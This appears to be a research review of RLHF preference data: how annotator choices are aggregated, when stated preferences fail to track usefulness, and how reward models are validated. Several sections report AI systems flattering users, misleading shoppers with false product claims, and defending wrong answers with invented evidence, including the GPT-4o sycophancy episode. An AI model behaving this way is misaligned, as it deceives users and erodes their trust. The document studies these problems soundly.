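Developers can try to detect hidden disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset in which annotators picked the more helpful response for half the pairs and the less harmful one for the other half. The reward model's input doesn't include which criterion the annotator used.

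The test used jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range of scores, the figure fell to 20% or 13%, depending on the version of the method, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A helpful but harmful answer has a wide range, so this rule penalizes it. For feedback on cover letters, the same rule would favor replies that nobody strongly dislikes, which may not be the most useful.

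### Should the compromise win?

The balanced reply could reasonably come first, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40% of people rank the gentle one last. Many people seem to accept this kind of reasoning. In *Interpreting the Will of the People*, Ambuehl and Bernheim studied how people think a group should combine its members' rankings, and found that few people simply followed the majority and that rules favoring compromise were common.

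*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), by contrast, calls the same pattern counterintuitive. In its example, three of five people prefer blue to red, but red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6 because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues also mention the classic complaint that the Borda count favors bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

A stronger objection is that the winner depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Suppose the language model writes four nearly identical gentle replies, along with the balanced and blunt ones. Each gentle reply now wins 54% of its comparisons on average and the balanced one wins 52%, so the gentle replies come first although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but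 how well it works depends on how well the developer measures similarity.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie, which a single comparison between two responses doesn't. In this example, people who want the gentle reply can help it by claiming to prefer the blunt reply to the balanced one. If just over 20 of every 100 people do this, the balanced reply's average falls below 60% and the gentle reply wins.

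A developer can unintentionally change which reply the system learns to give by choosing how many annotators judge each pair, a choice that probably looks like a question of budget. According to Halpern and colleagues, many projects replace individual answers with a majority verdict before training. Suppose a project does this for many prompts like this one. With three annotators per pair, the gentle reply wins 65% of the verdicts against each rival, and the balanced reply stays ahead with an average of 68%. With five, the gentle reply takes the lead with 68%, and the balanced reply averages 66%.

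*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does follow majorities if a single person labels each comparison. But the recorded majority for each pair is then just that person's choice, which will be the minority view 40% of the time when people split 60/40.

All this assumes that each response can have its own score. Real reward models compute scores from shared parameters, which can cause stranger errors. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Halpern and colleagues study rewards that are weighted sums of features. They explain that such a reward can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers it, because the same weights have to fit all the other comparisons. As an extreme example, if a reward model could measure only length and was trained on data where short replies usually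 win, it would score a longer reply lower even if everyone preferred it.

One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't assign each answer a single score. It trains the system to give answers that no other answer would beat more than half the time, averaged over annotators. Gölz and colleagues prove that it has the best possible worst case in their model. In the cover letter example, it would always give the gentle reply, which wins both its pairwise comparisons but is the last choice of 40% of people. Its advantage is clearer when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which can happen even if every person's own ranking is consistent. Scores can't represent this cycle, whereas Nash learning gives each of the three answers some of the time.

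*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes aligning systems in proportion to the population's preferences. If that meant giving the gentle reply 60% of the time and the balanced one 40%, to match the share of users who prefer each, users would get their first choice 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% if everyone got the gentle reply. Varying the replies would give more users their first choice only if the system could predict which reply each user prefers.

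To tell whether an average hides disagreement, developers need to know which choices came from the same person. With only one comparison per person, they can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that strongly disagrees. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of people. Developers could then train several reward models, or let users choose.

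### Annotators and users

The result of any rule for combining preferences depends on whose preferences go into it. In the example, the gentle reply wins the Borda count once the people who rank it first make up more than two thirds of the group. If they make up 70% of annotators but 60% of users, the reward model will rank the gentle reply first, although the same method applied to users would favor the balanced one. The Swiss citizenship survey had a similar problem when students and staff stood in for voters.

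*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) offers some evidence on how preferences vary. It analyzes what 1,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries wrote when the PRISM survey asked them how an AI model should behave. The table shows some of the larger differences between groups, with other characteristics held constant.

| Group | Request | Difference in percentage points |
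|---|---|---|
| Men | Friendliness and care | −12.5 |
| People with graduate or professional degrees | Truthfulness | +10.7 |
| People with graduate or professional degrees | Politeness | −11.2 |
| Latin Americans | Truthfulness | −13.3 |
| People in Germanic Europe | Prudence, such as admitting uncertainty | +21.4 |

The researchers tested many differences without prior hypotheses, so some of the differences they found may be due to chance. Two people who sorted the answers into categories also agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement).

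Even if the differences are real, balancing annotators by demographic group may have little effect. Raising the share of annotators with graduate degrees from 30% to 70% would lower the share who ask for politeness by about 4.5 percentage points. Most disagreement about politeness is between people with similar education, so a developer would do better to measure users' preference for politeness directly and weight annotators to match.

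All the study's participants were paid, English-speaking crowdworkers, so it can't show how much annotators differ from users. People who ask a chatbot for help with a cover letter may differ from these crowdworkers in ways that demographic categories don't capture, such as how much rejection they have experienced.

### What people say they want

PRISM's written answers also contain information that pairwise choices leave out. Truthfulness was the most common request, from 49% of participants, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources or the consensus of experts. Others wanted all sides of an argument, or facts that people might find offensive. As with "helpful", two careful annotators may therefore choose different answers, and we can't tell why from their choices alone.

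Participants wanted opposite things on some matters. About 15% gave a view on whether an AI should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed views. If those with clear views chose between a humanlike reply and a neutral one, about 63% would pick the humanlike one. A reward model trained on those choices would score the humanlike reply 0.54 higher and push the system toward such replies for everyone, including the participant who called humanlike AI "very creepy".

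Many requests were conditional. One participant wrote that an AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that comparisons can't capture such conditions, but this seems too strong. A reward model reads the prompt as well as the response, so it could learn this rule from a dataset in which some prompts ask the AI to sound human and others don't. It couldn't learn the rule if none of the prompts asked for this.

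People don't always choose what they ask for. The researchers read 50 of the PRISM conversations and found that 12 contained factual claims, nine of them with at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the response with the most mistakes. These users may have cared less about truth than participants' written answers suggest, or they may have wanted the truth and failed to spot the errors. If they missed the errors, a fact-checking tool would help more than asking a different question.

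Written answers also have limits. People can ask for truthfulness without giving anything up, and they may not mention qualities they take for granted. The answers averaged 40 words, which leaves little room to discuss trade-offs. They are more useful for finding out what to test than for deciding how much weight each value should get.

Comparisons also don't distinguish what an annotator would like for herself from what she thinks is good for the public. In the survey, 18% of participants objected to AI that is biased or tries to influence its users. An annotator might share that objection and still enjoy a reply that argues for her own side in an election. A project could ask annotators which reply in each pair they would rather receive, and which one the system should give to everyone who asks. The two answers would nearly always match for the goldfish poems but might often differ for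 political questions, where a developer who trained only on the first answer could build a system that its own annotators oppose.

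## Do preferred responses serve users better afterwards?

Someone who picks a reply about her own cover letter presumably expects it to help her. Researchers can check whether it does by recording what happens when people use AI responses. If the reply she preferred turns out to be worse, there are three likely explanations: she couldn't tell which reply was better, she could have told but had nothing at stake, or she liked something in the reply, such as its praise, that she wouldn't endorse later. The remedy depends on the explanation. More information helps only if she couldn't tell which reply was better, and making her use the reply she picks may not help if she chose it for its praise.

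### Picking a plan and then using one

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They had AI models write two step-by-step plans for each of 300 mathematics and trivia questions. The 126 participants saw both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer faster and more accurately, or declared a tie. They then had three minutes to answer the question using one of the plans, assigned at random. The researchers used 4,388 such attempts to estimate which plan in each pair helped people more, adjusting for each participant's skill.

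People's choices in the 5,584 comparisons were poor predictors of which plan would be more helpful. The plan that more people preferred was the more helpful one in less than 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Reward models predicted helpfulness no better.

Part of the shortfall comes from measurement, because each plan had only about seven attempts. Suppose 70% of people would succeed with one plan and 50% with the other. After seven attempts with each, the better plan would be ahead only about 78% of the time, counting ties as half, so even a perfect judge would seem to be wrong on more than a fifth of pairs. The researchers also used speed, which would help somewhat. It is harder to explain why participants were about as fast and accurate with plans they had personally preferred as with plans they had rejected.

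People liked plans that were short and that echoed the wording of the question, but neither feature predicted success. Balepur and colleagues read the 129 cases in which users had preferred an unhelpful plan and concluded that users had missed flaws, fallen for steps that looked good, or avoided unfamiliar methods. People often failed with unhelpful plans because they carried out a valid step badly, so a participant would have had to predict her own mistakes to choose well. She also had little reason to try hard, since her pick didn't affect which plan she got.

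People sometimes lack the knowledge to judge a response. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) covers questions from people whose abusers use technology against them. Participants rated how confident they would be in following each answer and how difficult it would be. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and those they considered flawed. An answer that leaves out an important precaution may be just as easy to follow as one that includes it.

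A weak link between preference and usefulness isn't always harmful. Suppose how much people like a response is the sum of its usefulness U and its surface appeal A. If the relationship is linear, a response that people like one unit more is on average more useful by:

(var(U) + cov(U, A)) / var(U + A)

When appeal is unrelated to usefulness, the covariance is zero and the result is positive, so training on what people like still makes responses more useful, though slowly. The result is negative when appeal varies more than usefulness and the two have a strong negative correlation. For example, if the standard deviation is 1 for usefulness and 2 for appeal, and their correlation is −0.6, the numerator is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the responses people prefer tend to be less useful. The appeal of a short plan is probably close to unrelated to its usefulness, so it does little harm. Praise for a weak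 cover letter is more dangerous because it tends to replace criticism.

### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that training raised human approval with hardly any gain in correctness. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Thirty-five people hired online then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

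| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

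The researchers paid judges $3 for a correct verdict on a story question and $1.50 for a wrong one, so the judges had a reason to be careful. Even so, they apparently couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests a person would think of.

It is much less clear that ordinary RLHF teaches this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the story task was close to impossible. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the software cut them to under 500 before passing them to the model, which removed the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models weren't given the stories at all. Because the model usually lacked the information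 to answer and the reward models couldn't check its answers against the story, training could teach it little except how to sound right.

Chandna and colleagues used full stories and a newer model to rerun the version based on Chatbot Arena votes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, so a reward learned from people's preferences made the answers more correct. They changed several things at once, however, and didn't rerun the other two versions or the study with human judges. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone can't explain the original decline.

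Wen and colleagues' human results are still good evidence that people under time pressure can approve well-argued wrong answers. The rerun suggests that whether training exploits this weakness depends heavily on whether the reward model has what it needs to check an answer. A project that hides a user's documents from its annotators to save time may recreate the same fault.

### Feedback after the consequences

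An annotator who rates advice straight away must guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that guess. For example, a shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution will be pleased with a chatbot that falsely tells her the cheapest one has it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) proposes asking for feedback only after showing the evaluator the consequences. Because real consequences are slow and sometimes harmful, an AI model simulates them. The simulated outcome depends on the product's actual features, so the chatbot can't improve it by exaggerating.

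Liang and colleagues first tested the method without any people. A chatbot knew the features of three products, and a larger AI model played a customer with one firm requirement. They scored each purchase by its utility to the customer:

- −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement
- 0 if she bought nothing
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid

A customer who paid $1,860 for a television when another suitable one cost $1,438 would have a utility of 0.77. After training on immediate feedback, one small chatbot had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. When the simulated customer learned whether her purchase met the requirement before giving feedback, the trained chatbot's rating was lower, at 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the small model simulated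 the outcomes itself, less accurately.

Two hundred people then shopped with one of two chatbots, each trained on a different kind of simulated feedback. Participants rated the service, learned whether what they had bought met their requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome |
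|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have seen no reason to prefer the more honest one. The ratings correlated significantly with utility only for the chatbot trained on later feedback. Satisfied customers had usually bought the right thing when the chatbot told the truth, so the same rating scale can work well for one system and badly for another.

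Hindsight was easier in the experiment than it can be in real use, though. Participants were role-playing with a requirement the researchers had given them, and the later information showed whether the specific claim the chatbot might have lied about was true. A real user may learn much less, such as a job applicant who never hears back from an employer.

Customers may also never find out about an option they missed. In one example, a simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on later feedback recommended one for $950 and didn't mention another suitable model for $770. She paid $180 more than she needed to, but had no reason to complain because she got what she had asked for.

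Real outcomes are also noisy. Suppose an honest reply about a cover letter raises the chance of an interview from 10% to 15%. If one applicant used the honest reply and a similar applicant used the flattering one, both would have the same result 78% of the time. When their results differed, the applicant who used the honest reply would be the one who got the interview in only 61% of cases. For a single pair, a competent annotator's opinion could well be a better label than the outcome. Reliably detecting the 5-point difference would take about 690 applicants per group. Outcome data are therefore more useful for checking which kinds of reply work than for labeling individual pairs.

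### Flattering advice

The best-known evidence that people like advice that may be bad for them comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being a person whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

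In the live conversations, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's responses 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Afterwards, they were also 1.03 points more confident that they had been right and 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The last two effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not.

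Most of these outcomes are intentions, and nobody tracked how the relationships fared. People do seem to act on such conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a finding by Luettgau and colleagues that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. It is unclear whether apologizing less is worse. The Reddit verdict provides a debatable standard for the imagined disputes. In the real conflicts, some of the 800 were presumably in the right, and apologizing might not have helped them.

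The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't separate the effect of being agreed with from the effect of being criticized. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the advice separately from its verdict, and a warm, humanlike tone had no significant effect on people's certainty or their willingness to make amends. A developer may therefore be able to keep a chatbot's tone friendly without having it endorse the user.

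Those participants rated only one chatbot each. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best. They were no more likely than others to say their favorite gave the most useful advice, so many of them may have picked the chatbot they wanted to talk to without being mistaken about its usefulness.

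In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one AI model four sets of instructions, ranging from putting accuracy first to agreeing with the user at almost any cost. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. But when 200 people each discussed political questions with one of the four versions, the accuracy-first version got the lowest ratings for both satisfaction and respect. Its respect rating averaged 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. More flattery didn't always win more approval, though. The ordinary version was rated about as highly as the two sycophantic ones, perhaps because it was already fairly agreeable.

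Another 198 people got feedback from one of the four versions on two emails they had written, a task much like the cover letter. Their emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and the final quality didn't differ significantly between versions. The margins of error reach about 0.2 points, so a worthwhile difference is still possible. Naveed and Fain measured approval in the political discussions and writing quality in the email task, using different people for each, so their results can't show whether anyone preferred feedback that helped them less.

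Even when a study measures an outcome well and finds no benefit, people may have benefited in ways it didn't measure. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to divide money between charities. Most participants preferred having an AI facilitator, although facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement. Many of them liked its summaries of what everyone had said. A clearer discussion can be valuable even if it doesn't bring people closer to agreement.

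A pleasant conversation may not have a lasting effect on well-being. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user to chatbots that avoided one. Over a month of conversations, the relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood in the moment by about 2.5 points more on a percentage scale. This benefit shrank with repeated use, and people's longer-term psychological and social health did not improve. These results are a reason not to treat momentary mood as a measure of well-being, but they aren't evidence of harm.

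*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for harm in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. An AI classifier flagged those in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming that colleagues were conspiring against the user. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type appearing in 0.076% of conversations. In 0.018%, users showed signs of having acted against their own values or interests, such as regret at having followed the advice. The true share may be higher, since users who regret taking advice may not return to say so.

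### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

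Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test that gave a small share of users the new version and compared it with the old one. Such tests draw on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, and it generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy evaluation that could block a release. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

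These users were asking their own questions, so the problem wasn't that they were judging replies meant for strangers. Having a stake in the conversation gives people a reason to care whether the advice is good, but it also means a reply can flatter them. A paid annotator reading praise of somebody else's cover letter isn't the one being praised. Chandna and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that optimizing for users' feedback has produced misleading behavior in real products, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows much about training on annotators' feedback.

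OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users favored the update or whether the same people later changed their minds. Its account of the causes was an early assessment. Still, the episode shows that a company can have favorable feedback from real users and still release a version it has to withdraw within days. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

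### Is behavior a better standard?

If ratings reward flattery, replacing them with a measure of behavior, such as whether people keep using the system, can also reward the wrong thing. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a user with two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one that considers whether her time is well spent. In their model, even a platform that wants to help her sees only how much she consumes.

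In a simplified version of their model, a visit begins with n items that are each worth one unit more to her than whatever else she could be doing. After that, nothing more is worth her time, but each new item has a probability p of drawing her in anyway, at a cost of one unit. On average:

items viewed = n + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = n − p / (1 − p)

| Version of the app | n | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
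|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| More tempting | 10 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| More useful | 18 | 0.5 | 19 | 17 |

Both new versions raise engagement to 19 items, but one removes nearly all of the benefit and the other almost doubles it. If p rose to 0.95, she would view 29 items and lose 9 units, and a user who foresaw this would stop opening the app. So engagement can rise with temptation at first and then collapse. A chatbot that ends each answer by offering to do more could increase use either by being helpful or by being hard to leave.

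Researchers can also ask people what they want to see instead of inferring it from engagement. In early 2023, Milli and colleagues had 806 Twitter users judge posts that the site's engagement-based algorithm had picked for them and the latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm's picks included more emotional posts and more hostility toward political opponents. Overall, users slightly preferred these picks to the latest posts, so engagement was a reasonable guide to what they said they wanted. It was not a reasonable guide for political posts, and users said the algorithm's picks made them feel worse about their political opponents.

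Milli and colleagues also ranked posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry and hostile material, but may have increased the share of posts that agreed with the user's politics. Asking people what they want might therefore not remove sycophancy from a chatbot, since some people want agreement.

People's stated priorities are also hard to turn into a reward, because they don't translate easily into features of a response. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said mattered to them with their ratings of 29,347 responses. People who prioritized a quality favored models that others saw as strong on it, but they didn't favor responses that scored higher on it by measures computed from the text. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never asked about, were linked to the ratings at least as strongly as those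 measures.

People are sometimes wrong about what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants named urgency as their main reason for wanting an AI's help with an email, but urgency didn't predict which emails they wanted help with. The paper suggests they named it because stressful emails are easier to remember and being short of time is a respectable excuse. A developer who used urgency to decide when to offer help would have chosen the wrong emails.

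So people's behavior predicts what they will do better than their stated wishes do, but their stated wishes are better evidence that they would like to act differently.

### Telling the three failures apart

Any of the three failures could lead someone to choose the flattering reply, but a developer can tell them apart by changing one thing about the task at a time.

| What went wrong | Clearest evidence | What should change the choice |
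|---|---|---|
| The annotator couldn't tell which response was better | Paid judges who approved wrong answers; shoppers whom a chatbot had misled | The missing facts, more time, or a way to check |
| She could tell but had no stake | Hypothetical bias in surveys | Having to use the response |
| She liked something she wouldn't endorse later | Regret in some conversations with Claude | Time to reflect, or experience of the results |

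Suppose annotators prefer a reply that praises a cover letter to one that criticizes it. The developer could tell a random half of them that the letter's first line names the wrong employer, which the praising reply doesn't mention. If those annotators switch to the critical reply, the others had missed the mistake. If everyone already knew about the mistake and people switch only when they have to send the letter themselves, they had preferred the praise because the choice had no consequences for them.

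The third failure is hard to establish, despite the attention flattery gets. The evidence would have to come from people who had the relevant facts, chose praise when the choice mattered, and later regretted it. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study changed their ratings after learning that their purchases didn't meet their requirements, which is an example of the first failure. Cheng and colleagues didn't ask participants weeks later whether they were glad of the advice. The users who expressed regret to Claude come closest, but they are few and self-selected, and some of them may also have been missing facts.

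Luck can also distort later judgments. An applicant who follows sound advice and gets no interview may decide the advice was bad, and one who gets the job after sending a poor letter may feel grateful for the praise. Asking people about the advice after they have revised and sent the letter, but before they hear from the employer, would remove much of this distortion. If they had known about the mistakes, had to rely on the reply, and would still choose the praise a month later, none of the three failures explains their choice. The developer could still train for more criticism, but would have to defend that as a judgment about what is good for users, not as a correction of their preferences.

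## How can a preference dataset be validated?

Developers usually test a reward model by its held-out accuracy. They set aside some of the comparisons, train on the rest, and count how often the model gives the higher score to the response that the annotator chose. This shows whether the model predicts the labels, but the labels may be wrong. In an earlier example, 70% of annotators chose criticism of a cover letter, although 60% of people with a letter to send would have used the praise. A reward model that always favors the criticism would get 70% of the held-out labels right, while one that always favors the praise would get only 30% right, even though it agrees with more of the people who have a letter to send.

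### What limits held-out accuracy

Random slips limit the score even when nothing is systematically wrong. At the average reliability in conjoint experiments, 77%, the swapping error t is about 13%. A reward model that knew every annotator's preference would therefore match only 87% of the recorded choices. If a is the share of preferences that a model gets right, and its mistakes are unrelated to the slips, then:

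measured accuracy = a(1 − t) + (1 − a)t

A measured accuracy of 75% would mean that the model gets about 84% of preferences right.

Disagreement between annotators lowers the limit further, because a reward model gives each response one score. If 80% of annotators prefer response A in every pair, the model does best by always favoring A, and with the same swapping error it would match 72% of the labels. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a best result of just under 69% on 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes, even with ties left out. That could be close to the limit or well below it, and we can't tell which without knowing how often the voters would have repeated their own choices and how often they would have agreed with one another.

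Held-out pairs also come from the same annotators, instructions and language models as the training pairs, so a flaw in data collection affects both.

### Do reward-model benchmarks predict the trained system?

Benchmarks partly address this last problem by testing reward models on pairs from other sources, often pairs where someone has checked which answer is correct. Developers who rely on a benchmark assume that training with a higher-scoring reward model produces a better system.

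Frick and colleagues used human votes to test which measures of a reward model predict the quality of a language model trained on its preferences. They took nine reward models that did well on RewardBench, an established benchmark, and had each one score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They used these scores to choose a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, then trained a separate copy of a small Llama model on each reward model's pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained copies and three unmodified models. A reward model's accuracy on earlier Arena votes best predicted how its copy was rated, with a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings, and four of the nine copies were rated slightly below the model they started from.

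The study covered only nine reward models, so its correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers found it by comparing many measures. Arena votes also supplied both the benchmark and the outcome, so the study is evidence that reward models which agree with Arena voters produce systems those voters like. The correlation could be just as high if the voters tended to prefer flattering answers.

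*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on newly collected prompts, most of them with one correct answer and three wrong ones. Scores on the benchmark closely predicted how well reward models picked the best of 16 answers written by a language model, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models.

Benchmark scores predicted reinforcement learning results much less well. In training runs with 17 reward models, those with low scores gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well. Some of the highest scorers did badly because their base model differed from that of the system being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results. This may also explain the negative correlation in the earlier study, which included only reward models that were already good.

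Training is harder to predict because it changes which answers the system writes. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simplified model in which training pushes the system toward each answer with a strength of:

probability of writing the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a system writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones the rest of the time, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. Training pushes the system toward each answer in proportion to the answer's probability times its reward above that average, which is 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the excellent one. Training can therefore get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a very low score would be less accurate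 but would speed up progress. Errors on answers that the system almost never writes have hardly any effect.

Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The reward models' accuracy correlated below 0.4 with the language models' improvement, and sometimes negatively. A version of accuracy that ignores errors likely to be harmless usually correlated more strongly, but still below 0.4. The researchers measured improvement with another reward model, so it is unclear how well accuracy would predict people's opinions of the trained language models.

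A reward model can also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. In its example, a user's presentation has gone terribly, and the reward model correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but it does so because that reply has bullet points. The verdict counts as accurate, yet a system trained on such verdicts may learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

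Two reward models scored within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks. Training with the first steadily improved a language model, but training with the second made it much worse even as the language model's reward kept rising. On one benchmark, the second reward model gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the first.

Lai and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the systems trained with them. When a verdict counted only if its reason was also sound, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. However, the comparison covers only about seven reward models, several of them variants of one another. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, also supplied the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

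*Nemotron-Cascade* also reports that accuracy is an unreliable guide, since higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily lead to better results on Arena Hard. Training with a small reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while training with the largest one kept their length much more stable.

New benchmarks often predict the performance of trained systems better than older ones do, at least in their makers' own tests. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in how the trained systems performed, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained over 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports a higher correlation with performance than its rivals. A benchmark probably predicts best when it resembles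 the task the researchers chose for testing the trained systems, so a developer should look for one that resembles what her own users do.

### A protocol for checking the preferences

A developer has to build checks into the data collection to test the preferences in the dataset, because benchmarks test the reward model. The steps below are one order for doing this.

| Step | What it can detect | What it misses |
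|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the question and the users | Vague criteria, unsuitable annotators | Whether annotators follow the definition |
| 2. Repeat some pairs | Slips, choices without a preference behind them | Mistakes that people make every time |
| 3. Swap the positions | A habit of picking one side | Biases about the text itself |
| 4. Reword the instructions | Choices that depend on the wording | Misreadings that survive the new wording |
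| 5. Allow ties on a subset | Indifference that a forced choice hides | Why people are indifferent |
| 6. Randomize features on a subset | Which features decide choices | Features that nobody thought to vary |
| 7. Make some choices count | The effect of having nothing at stake | Mistakes people make even when it matters |
| 8. Follow some users | Choices that people regret or that don't help | Slow or unmeasured effects |
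| 9. Compare predictions with results | Whether the annotations predict what users want | Changes after the study |

Validation starts with defining "better", because every later check depends on that definition. "Which reply would be more useful to someone who has to send this letter tomorrow?" is clearer than "Which reply is better?" because it specifies a user and a purpose. Clayton and colleagues recommend trying out a draft of the questions on a small group, then immediately asking them what they took each question to mean.

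Repeated comparisons work best when the same person sees the same pair later in the session with the sides swapped. Someone who always picks the left-hand reply will then contradict herself every time. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, demographic and psychological characteristics explained very little about which raters were inconsistent, so a developer can't replace the repeats by recruiting a supposedly reliable type of person.

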